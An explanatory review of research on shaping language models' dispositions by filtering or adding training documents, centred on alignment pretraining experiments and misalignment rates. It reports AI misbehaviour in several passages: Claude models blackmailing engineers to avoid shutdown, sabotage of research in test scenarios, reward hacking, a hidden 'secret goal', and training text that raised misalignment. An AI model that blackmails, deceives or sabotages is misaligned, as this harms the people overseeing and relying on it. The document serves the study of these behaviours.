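# Adding counterexample documents or deleting offending documents to change a language model's dispositions

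## What does it mean to change a model's dispositions by editing its training text?

Developers train a large language model on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. A training program adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. Along with grammar and facts, the model acquires dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations, such as deferring to people or deceiving them. A developer who wants to change an unwanted disposition can delete the documents that teach or strengthen it, or add counterexample documents, which show the wanted behaviour where a reader might expect the unwanted one. It is not obvious why either edit should work, since most of these documents are stories and commentary about characters, and the developer wants to change how a piece of software behaves.

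### From text to characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the usual account in *The Persona Selection Model* and do not claim it is original. Predicting text well takes more than word statistics. A model needs something like the multiplication procedure to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and something like an understanding of the characters to continue a story. In one of their examples, Linda hopes her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. A model that produces this ending has to represent what David wants and how someone like him would act on it.

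Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic call such simulated characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more tightly as the traits, values and habits of style that persist across one speaker's documents. The speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends, but the way their behaviour responds to the situation stays constant, so persona and situation together predict what the speaker does next.

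An AI assistant is produced the same way. If a base model, which has had only this first training on documents, is given a dialogue between a user and someone labelled "Assistant" and writes the Assistant's lines, the result is already a rudimentary assistant. The Assistant is another character, and the model bases the character's conduct on what the corpus suggests about characters of that kind. Later training establishes that the Assistant is an AI, so those characters include fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

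In probabilities, with x for the prompt, a for an action and c for a character, the account comes to this:

P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(a | c, x)

The sum runs over every character the model can simulate. The first factor is how strongly the prompt points to a given character, and the second is what that character would do given that prompt. The formula simplifies a good deal, and no network computes the sum explicitly, but it shows that training text can change both which character the model simulates as the Assistant and how that character behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the spread of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to play a particular persona. This is one kind of learned prior, which is what a model predicts, and so tends to do, because of earlier training, unless something later changes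 this.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. On a rival view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant only to pursue them. If that view is right, better stories about AI would improve the Assistant character without changing the underlying network's aims.

### The training stages

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for every stage of training an open model family, which makes it a convenient example. Pretraining first used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls but also from academic PDFs. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, along with some instructions and worked reasoning. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, taught the model to handle longer inputs. Finally, post-training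 turned the model into an assistant in three steps: training on example conversations, training on comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a reward more likely.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The size of this phase varies accordingly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) compiles token counts for Olmo 3 and for a second open model, whose post-training data is called SmolTalk2. The table compares these counts with those of the research models of Tice and colleagues, which were trained on far less text.

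| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion, with the long-input stage | 45 billion for the whole family |
| Model with SmolTalk2 data | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion, with the long-input stage | 37.5 billion |
| Tice and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion, conversations only |

Post-training accounts for less than 1 percent of the tokens in every row, so nearly all the text a model is trained on about how people and AI systems behave comes before post-training.

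A developer can delete text from any stage of training, but only before the model trains on it. After that, the text has already affected the model's parameters, and deleting it doesn't undo the effect. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, after which its developers filtered the same corpus again with a substantially higher quality threshold and trained on another 1 trillion tokens of what remained. The stricter filter affected only the later training, and the documents it removed had presumably already influenced the model. Removing that influence altogether would have meant starting over, which takes a lot of computing even at research scale. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips.

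Addition has no such deadline, because new documents can enter the pretraining mix, the midtraining mix, or a separate round of training on a finished assistant. Both operations are familiar. Developers routinely filter web text for quality, and Ettinger and colleagues also upsampled their better documents, making them appear more often in the training data.

### What each edit does to a corpus

Suppose a corpus holds a million documents, of which 1,000 are stories about AI systems. In 800 of them the AI deceives people, and in 200 it is honest. (The numbers are invented.)

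Deletion means running a filter, either a list of blocked words or a classifier, and discarding what it catches. Filters miss some offending documents and discard some harmless ones. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 stories in which an AI could gain by lying, and the AI lies in 800 of them. A filter that removes 700 of the deceptive stories and 50 of the honest ones would cut the deceptive share from 80 to 40 percent, but leave only a quarter as many stories. Addition means writing new stories in which the AI tells the truth. Adding 2,000 of them to the original 1,000 would cut the deceptive share to 27 percent, but leave all 800 deceptive stories in the training text.

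Deletion and addition also leave the model with different evidence, which the percentages don't show. After deletion, the model has little evidence about AI systems of any sort, so its expectations about the Assistant must draw on other characters in the corpus, such as office workers, butlers, customer-service staff and con men. It also loses some knowledge, and may be poor at discussing or recognising deceptive AI. Addition preserves that knowledge, but what the model learns from the new documents may apply only in some contexts. For example, it could learn that AI systems lie in thrillers and tell the truth in the kind of document the developer added. Both terms in the formula above depend on the prompt, so a count of stories is only a rough guide to behaviour in any given situation.

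Experimenters also use different methods of filtering. Tice and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others drawn from the text that passed the filter, which kept the corpus the same size but repeated some harmless material. For their filtered comparison model, Minder and colleagues left harmful documents in the training batches and masked the loss on them, so the model still processed those documents but was not trained to predict them.

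### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Interest in these edits as a way of shaping dispositions owes much to *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a post that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published under the name TurnTrout on 2 March 2025. Its hypothesis is that text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against what its developers and users intend, helps to produce such AI. Novels, news reports and even technical papers on AI safety describe systems that deceive, grab resources and resist shutdown. According to the hypothesis, a model trained on them learns to expect such conduct from an AI and then behaves that way when asked to act as one. *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* includes a short history of the idea, which describes predecessors but credits Turner with explicitly proposing two remedies, filtering out the bad text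 and what he called "upweighting positive data".

One observation in favour comes from Marks and colleagues, who began Claude Opus 4's reply with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it. Their inference that the paperclips came from such writing seems sound, but the result is weak evidence about the model's dispositions, because the planted words already required a secret goal and the model only had to supply a plausible one.

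Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner himself calling the idea "pretty hypothetical". The AI Futures Project raises a stronger doubt. Its writers think pretraining is a minority influence on a model's alignment and post-training matters much more. Post-training's small share of the tokens is consistent with their view, because token counts don't measure influence. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and the long-input stage, and about nine for post-training, which is a far larger share of the training time than of the text.

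Both sides could be partly right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of the relevant post-training data was ordinary chat, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. They argue that because post-training hadn't covered this kind of situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. On this reading, the prior learned in pretraining governs a model's behavior only in situations that post-training doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues were explaining their own company's model after the fact, which is weaker evidence than training matched models on different text, as Tice and colleagues did at 6.9 billion parameters.

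### Synthetic document finetuning

Few corpora contain thousands of stories about scrupulous AI systems, so in practice another language model writes them. The standard procedure is synthetic document finetuning (SDF). *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes it in detail, using the deliberately false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The process begins with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers) and ideas for documents of each type. It writes the documents in full, then criticises and revises them. The variety of documents matters; when Slocum and colleagues trained only on paraphrases of the description, the fact carried over less well to new settings.

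The team then finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Each synthetic document opened with a tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions.

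The last step is testing, and direct questions about cakes are the least informative test. The researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether the higher temperature appeared unprompted. They also had a second model argue against the higher temperature over several turns. False claims that contradict only obscure knowledge mostly held up under these tests, but blatantly false ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, broke down easily.

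To target a disposition with this procedure, a developer writes text that portrays, for example, an AI that tells the truth when lying would benefit it, instead of a world with hot ovens. The timing also changes. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on such stories before it saw any chat data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also train the model between pretraining and alignment training, using documents that discuss the developer's written specification for the model's behavior.

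### Fact, disposition and character

The baking temperature is a fact, and a model believes it in the limited sense that its answers and actions agree with it. Honesty is a disposition, so testing for it requires putting the model in many situations where lying would be useful and counting how often it lies. It also matters which character has the disposition. After training on 2,000 stories about honest AI systems, a model might correctly report that the AIs in them are honest but still lie when it plays one. It might also play an honest AI in fiction but lie as the Assistant.

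Training a model on facts about a character can still change how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a model was trained on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found the same kind of transfer for a disposition that developers care about, reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Their documents discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations of it, and training on them could increase or decrease the actual behaviour. They describe the work as preliminary.

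Good behaviour can be tied to a name, just as the model spoke German when it was playing Pangolin. Kutasov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 through a scenario in which the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, and varied only the AI's name. The model misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had a randomly chosen other name. Safety training had evidently improved the Claude character more than it had improved the model's idea of AIs in general. The test cannot show whether the other names made the model draw on science fiction or merely fell outside what the safety training had covered.

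Conversely, the corpus can contain a good character that the Assistant never takes on. Post-training has to attach the Assistant to the character that pretraining installed, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They wrote first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, then post-trained on conversations in the same voice. When they kept the user prompts but restored the original answers, which were not in that voice, the benefit shrank.

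## Which works better when both are tried on the same model?

Tice and colleagues tried both edits on matched models, and adding documents worked much better than deleting them. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts and kinds of text about AI, then gave each model thousands of questions in which an AI could gain by misbehaving. The model trained on the untouched corpus chose the bad action 44.7 percent of the time. Deleting nearly all discussion of AI lowered that to 30.9 percent, while adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, with nothing deleted, lowered it to 9.2 percent. It is less clear whether deletion is still worth doing once the good documents are in the corpus, partly because the answer depends on how one calculates the benefit.

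### The models and their training text

Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining used 50 billion tokens, mostly web text from longer or higher-quality documents. One billion of the midtraining tokens were multiple-choice questions, included to train the models on the test's format. A full training run cost roughly $35,000.

Tice and colleagues made the filtered corpus with a blocklist of 685 terms. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough on their own to remove a document. Others worked only in pairs, so the filter removed a document if it contained both a word for a machine or other non-human intelligence, such as "robot", and a word from a list of negative terms. That list included "goals" as well as "kills" and "dangerous", so the filter would remove a school robotics club's page about its goals for the year. The blocklist flagged 9.30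 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. That left 453.5 billion different tokens of pretraining text, and repeats made up the rest.

The team made the filter broad on purpose, because they cared more about catching every offending document than about sparing harmless ones. They labelled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and aimed for a list that would catch all 230 while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. They say a filter this crude is probably unsuitable for a commercial model.

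Other language models wrote the added documents, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens (5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). For each of 2,671 test questions, the writing model received the situation, the action the AI took and the one it didn't. It wrote a research paper, news story, textbook chapter or film synopsis about an AI in that situation, explaining why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the other action. The instructions forbade copying the test's answer options word for word. On average, each question had 2,815 documents in which the AI behaved well.

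One of these documents is written as a research paper about an AI that checks another AI's code. The AI finds a security flaw and reports it, even though the report will trigger an audit that may also cover its own work. The paper argues against letting the flaw through to avoid attention, because that would be deception.

### The test

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or only appear to follow it while being loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety, with instructions to make the bad option look useful to the AI and to avoid cartoonish evil.

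The 2,671 questions with matching documents (the matched set) came from articles, essays and podcast transcripts. The other 1,503 (the unmatched set) came from a textbook. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the unmatched set, to test whether any improvement would carry over to new scenarios.

Every model answered each question in eight versions, using four prompt formats with the options in both orders. A model answering at random would score 50 percent, so the untouched model's 44.7 percent indicates a weak preference for the good option.

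A model that always picked the first option would also score 50 percent, because each option comes first half the time. The untouched model had the strongest position bias of the group, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been only a habit of answering "A". But the bias would have to be extreme to explain the gap. By simple arithmetic, a model with the filtered model's preferences would reach 44.7 percent only if it answered about 72 percent of questions by position alone, and so chose the first option about 86 percent of the time. Most of the prompts drew the first option between 40 and 60 percent of the time.

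The intended answers are mostly clear. GPT-5.2 chose the bad option less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

### The main result

The table gives the misalignment rates of the four models before any post-training, in percent.

| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
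| Untouched | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Good documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Filtered, and good documents added | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Adding text beat filtering on both sets of questions, although it changed only about 1 percent of the corpus's tokens, while filtering changed more than 9 percent. The improvement on the unmatched questions was nearly as large as on the matched ones, so the added documents did more than supply answers to particular questions.

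Filtering also worked. A model trained on almost no text about AI picked the good option more often than one trained on the usual amount, which supports the hypothesis that ordinary text about AI makes a model behave worse.

### Percentage points or odds

Filtering alone lowered the rate on the matched questions by 13.8 percentage points. With the good documents already in the corpus, it lowered the rate by 5.0 points, from 9.2 to 4.2 percent. The second drop had to be smaller, because a rate of 9.2 percent cannot fall by 13.8 points, so the difference is weak evidence that filtering is largely redundant once the good documents are added.

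The odds of misbehaving, meaning the chance that the model picks the bad option divided by the chance that it picks the good one, don't have this problem. They are 44.7 to 55.3, or 0.81, for the untouched model and 0.45 for the filtered model, so filtering multiplies the odds by about 0.55. When the good documents are added to the corpus, filtering lowers the odds from 0.101 to 0.044, a multiplier of 0.43. By this measure, filtering helped at least as much when combined with the added documents as it did alone.

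All the figures in the next table are arithmetic on the published rates.

| Effect of filtering | Matched, alone | Matched, with good documents | Unmatched, alone | Unmatched, with good documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points removed | 13.8 | 5.0 | 17.9 | 1.9 |
| Odds multiplied by | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how many bad actions filtering would prevent. In 1,000 decisions like those in the matched set, filtering would prevent 138 without the added documents and 50 with them. Odds are more useful for judging whether the two edits do the same thing, or for guessing what would happen in situations unlike the test.

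Suppose a more tempting situation multiplies every model's odds of misbehaving by ten. The model with only the added documents would then misbehave about 50 percent of the time, and the model with both edits about 30 percent. The difference would grow from 5 points to 20, even though filtering would have the same effect on the odds as before. A developer who dismissed filtering because it was worth only 5 points on an easy test might therefore miss a much larger benefit in harder situations.

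On the unmatched questions, filtering multiplies the odds by 0.42 alone but by 0.66 with the good documents present, so the two edits do seem to overlap there. The figures are also imprecise at such low rates. The published standard error is about one point for each of the two lower matched rates. If the errors are independent, one standard error either way puts the 0.43 between roughly 0.33 and 0.57, a range that includes the 0.55 for filtering alone. The data are consistent with filtering having about the same proportional effect in both cases, but they don't establish it.

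Tice and colleagues call the extra gain from filtering marginal and judge it too small to justify the work of filtering at scale and the risk of losing useful text. This is sound advice for a developer with time for only one edit. "Marginal" seems a little strong for an edit that removed more than half of the remaining bad answers on the matched questions, but the results after post-training give their position more support.

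### After post-training

Each model then went through the same post-training, with two passes over about 2.15 million example conversations followed by roughly a quarter of a million comparisons between better and worse answers. Smaller differences remained afterward. When the test opened with the instruction "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the untouched model chose the bad action 34 percent of the time on the matched questions, the filtered model 28 percent, and the model with good documents 9 percent. Without any such instruction, the rates were 35, 31 and 13 percent.

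Post-training helped the untouched model and did little for the model trained on added good documents, which got slightly worse in some versions of the test. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject. The safety examples in their post-training data mostly taught the models to refuse requests for dangerous or toxic content, while the added documents and the test were about deception, power-seeking and loss of control.

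This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the result shows about post-training, because an untouched model might have caught up if its post-training had included conversations about the right subject. With the helpful-honest-harmless instruction, the ordinary open models OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B scored 7.7 percent and 13.3 percent on the matched questions, compared with 9.3 percent for the model with good documents. The comparison is rough because those two models had more extensive training of other kinds, but it suggests that a developer can reach a rate near 9 percent on this test without a large supply of purpose-written stories about AI.

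Filtering helped less after post-training. On its own, it had lowered the rate by 13.8 points before post-training, but afterwards it lowered the rate by only 4 to 6 points on the two forms of the test just described. When filtering was combined with good documents throughout training, the rate fell from 9.3 to 7.3 percent with the helpful-honest-harmless instruction but rose from 13.2 to 15.6 percent without it. These last two differences are small and in opposite directions, so they could easily be noise.

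### Adding the documents late

Training a model from scratch for every new batch of documents would be slow and expensive, so Tice and colleagues also tested adding the good documents late in training. One model got them only during midtraining. Another finished midtraining without them, then trained on a billion more tokens, half of them good documents and half repeats of midtraining data. Each model got about 500 million tokens of good documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that got them throughout training.

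The rates below are percentages on the matched questions, for models with unfiltered corpora.

| When the good documents came | Before post-training | After, no system instruction | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Throughout training | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| After midtraining | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

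Before post-training, adding the counterexample documents later had a larger effect, and adding them last nearly eliminated the bad answers. Much of that advantage was lost in post-training. Without a system instruction, the rate of bad answers from the model that saw the documents last rose from 0.9 percent before post-training to 15.2 percent after it. That final rate was still close to the rate for the model that had seen ten times as much of the same kind of text.

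This is perhaps the most useful finding for a developer because the documents cost so little. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of documents, so 500 million tokens would cost around $250, and a developer could add them to an existing model.

The model that got the documents during midtraining saw as much good text as the model that got them last, but it did noticeably worse after post-training, at 24.2 percent against 15.2. Tice and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for this, and they describe the trend as less clear after post-training than before it. Late insertion can work nearly as well as a full run, but its success seems to depend on details that nobody yet understands.

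The effect of filtering also depended on when the good documents came. Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate from 6.0 to 2.3 percent when the good documents came in midtraining. When they came after midtraining, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 2.8 percent against 0.9. The same reversal appeared on the unmatched questions. One possible reason is that the last documents a model sees can outweigh the earlier ones, so deleting the older text matters little.

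### Adding bad examples

Tice and colleagues also tested whether stories about bad AIs make a model's conduct worse. They trained a model on the same amount of text as in the test with good AIs, but this time the AI took the bad action. The model's misalignment rate rose from 45 to 51 percent on the matched questions. It stayed at 40 percent on the unmatched questions, so the change didn't carry over to new scenarios.

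The late-insertion runs support the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis more strongly than this result does. Here, about 7.4 million documents in which AIs deceive people and grab power moved the model's rate only 6 points, to chance level. When such documents came only in midtraining, the rate reached 67 percent, and when they came after midtraining it reached 74 percent. The effect carried over to the unmatched questions, with rates of 60 and 68 percent. These results don't fit the argument that ordinary web text had already taught the model whatever such stories could teach it.

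Bad examples can therefore have a large effect, and the weak result came from the one model that saw them throughout training. That model's misalignment rate also fell sharply during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad documents in its training text hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues looked for a mistake in their set-up and found none that obviously explained the drop.

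After post-training, the same model scored 27 percent without a system instruction and 21 percent when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both rates are lower than those of the untouched model and even those of the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on plenty of bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it more distinctly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. If that is right, deletion could remove material that post-training depends on. The models trained on the bad documents late didn't benefit, and finished between 42 and 46 percent. Each of these numbers comes from a single run, so the idea is worth testing but too uncertain to rely on yet.

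### Was it a fair contest?

The deletion was less precisely targeted than the addition. Ideally, it would have removed accounts of treacherous AIs and left the rest, but the blocklist removed nearly everything about AI, including neutral news, technical writing and whatever good examples the web contained. It even removed a report on a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the ethical use of AI by the US Department of Defense. The 30.9 percent is therefore the result of removing nearly all text about AI. A filter that removed only the bad accounts might do better or worse, because it would keep the good examples but also a great deal of text that connects AI with danger in less obvious ways.

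The added documents, by contrast, directly targeted the test. A model that has read thousands of accounts of an AI reporting a security flaw can answer a question about whether an AI would report one without having much of a disposition to report flaws itself. Tice and colleagues built the unmatched set to address this objection, and the fall on that set from 39.6 to 5.9 percent is strong evidence against simple memorisation.

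Doing well on both sets of questions is weaker evidence of a general disposition, because the same model wrote both sets and the textbook covers many of the same risks as the articles. In most of the sample questions that Tice and colleagues print from either set, the AI reports something or leaves a decision to people in the good option, and conceals something or acts on its own in the bad one. A model could do well on both sets by learning that one pattern. The pattern would be useful if the model also followed it in real work, but a test made of similar questions can't show that it does.

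Replacing the targeted documents with fiction about kind AIs gave much worse results, and the paper accepts that this may be mainly because the targeted documents were closer to the test. It also mentions that many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery.

Each good document describes a temptation and explains why the AI turned it down, so the model learned about the dilemma as well as how to resolve it. Tice and colleagues think this is a likely reason the documents worked, and note that the filtered model had probably been trained on almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the benefit could come from the good example, the description of the dilemma, or both. Testing documents that described the same dilemmas but left them unresolved would have helped to separate the two effects.

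The first public version of the study added the good documents only to a filtered corpus, so readers couldn't tell how much of the improvement depended on the filter. Several people on the forum where it appeared asked for the same test without filtering. The later version includes that test, which produced the 9.2 percent score.

### Single runs and lost capability

Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so their standard errors reflect variation among the eight versions of the prompt and don't measure variation between training runs. To address this, they cite research finding that language-model training is fairly stable from run to run, and they measured the rates at several points during midtraining.

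The main result is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because the gap between filtering and addition is more than 20 points and goes in the same direction on the matched questions before and after post-training. The 5.0 points that filtering contributed on top of the added documents are much less certain, and the 1.9 points on the unmatched questions could be chance.

The late-insertion models give a cleaner comparison. They started from the same pretrained weights as the untouched model, which rules out differences that arose earlier. Two of them were then trained on an extra billion tokens, with only the content of the added documents changed. One finished at 0.9 percent and the other at 73.5 percent, so the difference in how they answered came from the content of those documents.

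Adding documents also seems to have reduced general ability. Over seven benchmarks, the average score after post-training was 49 percent for the untouched model, 48 for the filtered one, 45 for the model with good documents throughout and 47 for both late-insertion models. Tice and colleagues consider a loss of 2 to 4 points minor. They suspect the loss arose partly because earlier researchers had tuned the web corpus to several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition would move the corpus away from the best mix.

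Some scores fell by more than the average. The model with good documents throughout fell from 85 to 74 percent on a set of easy science questions, and from 66 to 55 percent on PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which guessing would score 50. But the model with both filtering and good documents kept its scores on those two tests and lost 11 points in mathematics. If the documents caused these losses, they should appear on roughly the same tests each time, so at least part of this looks like variation between runs. Lost ability can't explain the low misalignment rates, because a model that had become worse at understanding the questions would drift towards 50 percent, and these models moved away from it.

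### What a two-option question can measure

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are simple. Each takes a single turn, and the model only chooses between two descriptions of an action. More realistic tests would have the model use tools and work through a long task, which models of this size can't do well. They used their computing budget for many small models instead of a few larger ones, and accept that their results show which action a model tends to choose, not whether it would carry that action out.

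Some critics doubt that training on good examples addresses the main danger. They argue that power is useful for almost any goal, and that a sufficiently capable system could work this out whatever stories it had read. The training would then remove the clumsy misbehaviour seen in small models, but calculated misbehaviour would still appear later, when the system has a real chance of success. The experiment can't settle this, since none of its models could plan well enough to pose such a threat. It does address the narrower worry that models misbehave because people keep writing about AIs that misbehave. If such writing is a real cause, a developer can counteract much of its effect by adding text, without asking people to stop writing about the subject.

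The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the related concern that larger models might not take the added documents at face value. It suggests that as models acquire a more consistent picture of the world, they could come to represent synthetic stories about good AIs differently from what they learned from ordinary text. Its author compares this with Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts, which were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge. A commenter replied that this isn't an important factor in how current models learn, but allowed that future models might differ. The author still supports adding the documents because doing so takes few resources.

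## What can deletion achieve, and where does it stop?

Tice and colleagues used a crude word list, so a better filter might do more than lower the misalignment rate from 45 to 31 percent. Two other groups have used filtering to keep dangerous scientific knowledge out of language models, and one group's result held up under a long attempt to reverse it. There is little sign so far that deletion can do the same for a disposition. A model usually can't work out a particular fact about a virus that it has never read, but it still has to act somehow when it plays an AI system, even if it has never read about one.

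### How filters work

Filtering with a word list like the one Tice and colleagues used takes very little compute, but it can't distinguish a recipe for a toxin from a news story that mentions the toxin. A classifier, which is a model that scores how likely each document is to be harmful, can often tell them apart. The developer chooses a threshold and deletes the documents that score above it.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a small language model finetuned on labelled examples, and another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. A third counted a document as harmful if a model with extra exposure to harmful documents predicted it much better than a model without that extra exposure. Running Sonnet over a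 whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team scanned the corpus with the small model.

A two-stage pipeline saves computation by running the classifier only on documents that a word list has flagged. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built the list by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with at least two of those terms went to a small classifier. The list cleared almost 92 percent of the pretraining documents without the classifier, which used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. In the midtraining data, the list flagged 9.36 percent of documents, and adding the classifier cut the share deleted to 4.96 percent.

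A filter's recall is the share of the offending text that it catches, and its precision is the share of the deleted text that is offending. The invented filter from the first section, which removed 700 of 800 deceptive stories and 50 honest ones, has a recall of 87.5 percent and a precision of 93 percent. Deleting at a lower score raises recall but usually lowers precision, and precision falls most when offending text is rare. If 1 percent of a corpus is offending, and a filter catches 95 percent of that but also flags 2 percent of everything else, about two thirds of what it deletes will be harmless.

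Measuring recall requires documents whose correct labels are known. Chen and colleagues had none, so they asked Sonnet to write some by answering harmless and harmful exam questions. The Sonnet classifier scored 0.96 on these documents and the small model scored 0.94, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. But when the team combined the two classifiers to filter a real corpus, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A good score on a convenient test set is therefore weak evidence of good recall on the corpus being filtered.

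### What gets through

Suppose a corpus contains 40 billion tokens of offending text. This is plausible, since Tice and colleagues' list flagged about 46 billion tokens in their 500-billion-token corpus, though much of that text was harmless. If a filter had 95 percent recall, it would leave 2 billion tokens of offending text. That is four times the 500 million tokens of new stories that Tice and colleagues needed to drastically change a finished base model's answers. Reducing the remaining text to 500 million tokens would require 98.75 percent recall.

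It is also hard to confirm that a filter is that good. By the standard calculation, a filter that catches all 230 offending documents that Tice and colleagues labelled by hand could still miss up to 1.3 percent of such documents, at 95 percent confidence, which is 520 million tokens in this example. The calculation assumes that the 230 documents were a random sample and that nobody adjusted the list to fit them.

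But the comparison probably exaggerates the danger. The 500 million tokens matched the test closely and came at the end of training. The 2 billion leftover tokens would be scattered through the corpus, and many would mention the subject only in passing. Even the 5.5 billion tokens of bad stories that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training had only a small effect. A developer shouldn't assume that a filter has removed every offending document, but those that remain won't necessarily restore the disposition.

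Finetuning provides more direct evidence that a small remainder of the offending documents can have the full effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time to questions ranging from kitchen fires to what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow bad training leads to general bad behaviour. Training on a random 5 percent of the examples, about 295, produced a slightly higher rate than training on all of them, while training on 1 percent had little effect.

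A filter with 95 percent recall would leave that same 5 percent of the offending text. The experiment is a harsher test than real filtering, because the surviving examples were the model's entire finetuning set, whereas in a corpus they would be mixed with harmless text. But it shows that a disposition can reach its full strength from a small amount of offending text. Where that happens, deleting half or even nine tenths of that text may achieve very little.

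### Deleting dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to prevent 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Tice and colleagues later built their untouched model on the one that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without filtering.

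The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of the test that presents each answer separately, so that the model can't compare options. They retained somewhat more on the ordinary multiple-choice version, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by post-training methods. Even finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training protection, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

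O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding text to midtraining, using biology documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and finetuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time didn't produce a coherent false belief. Deletion therefore worked better than addition for knowledge, the reverse of what Tice and colleagues found for behaviour.

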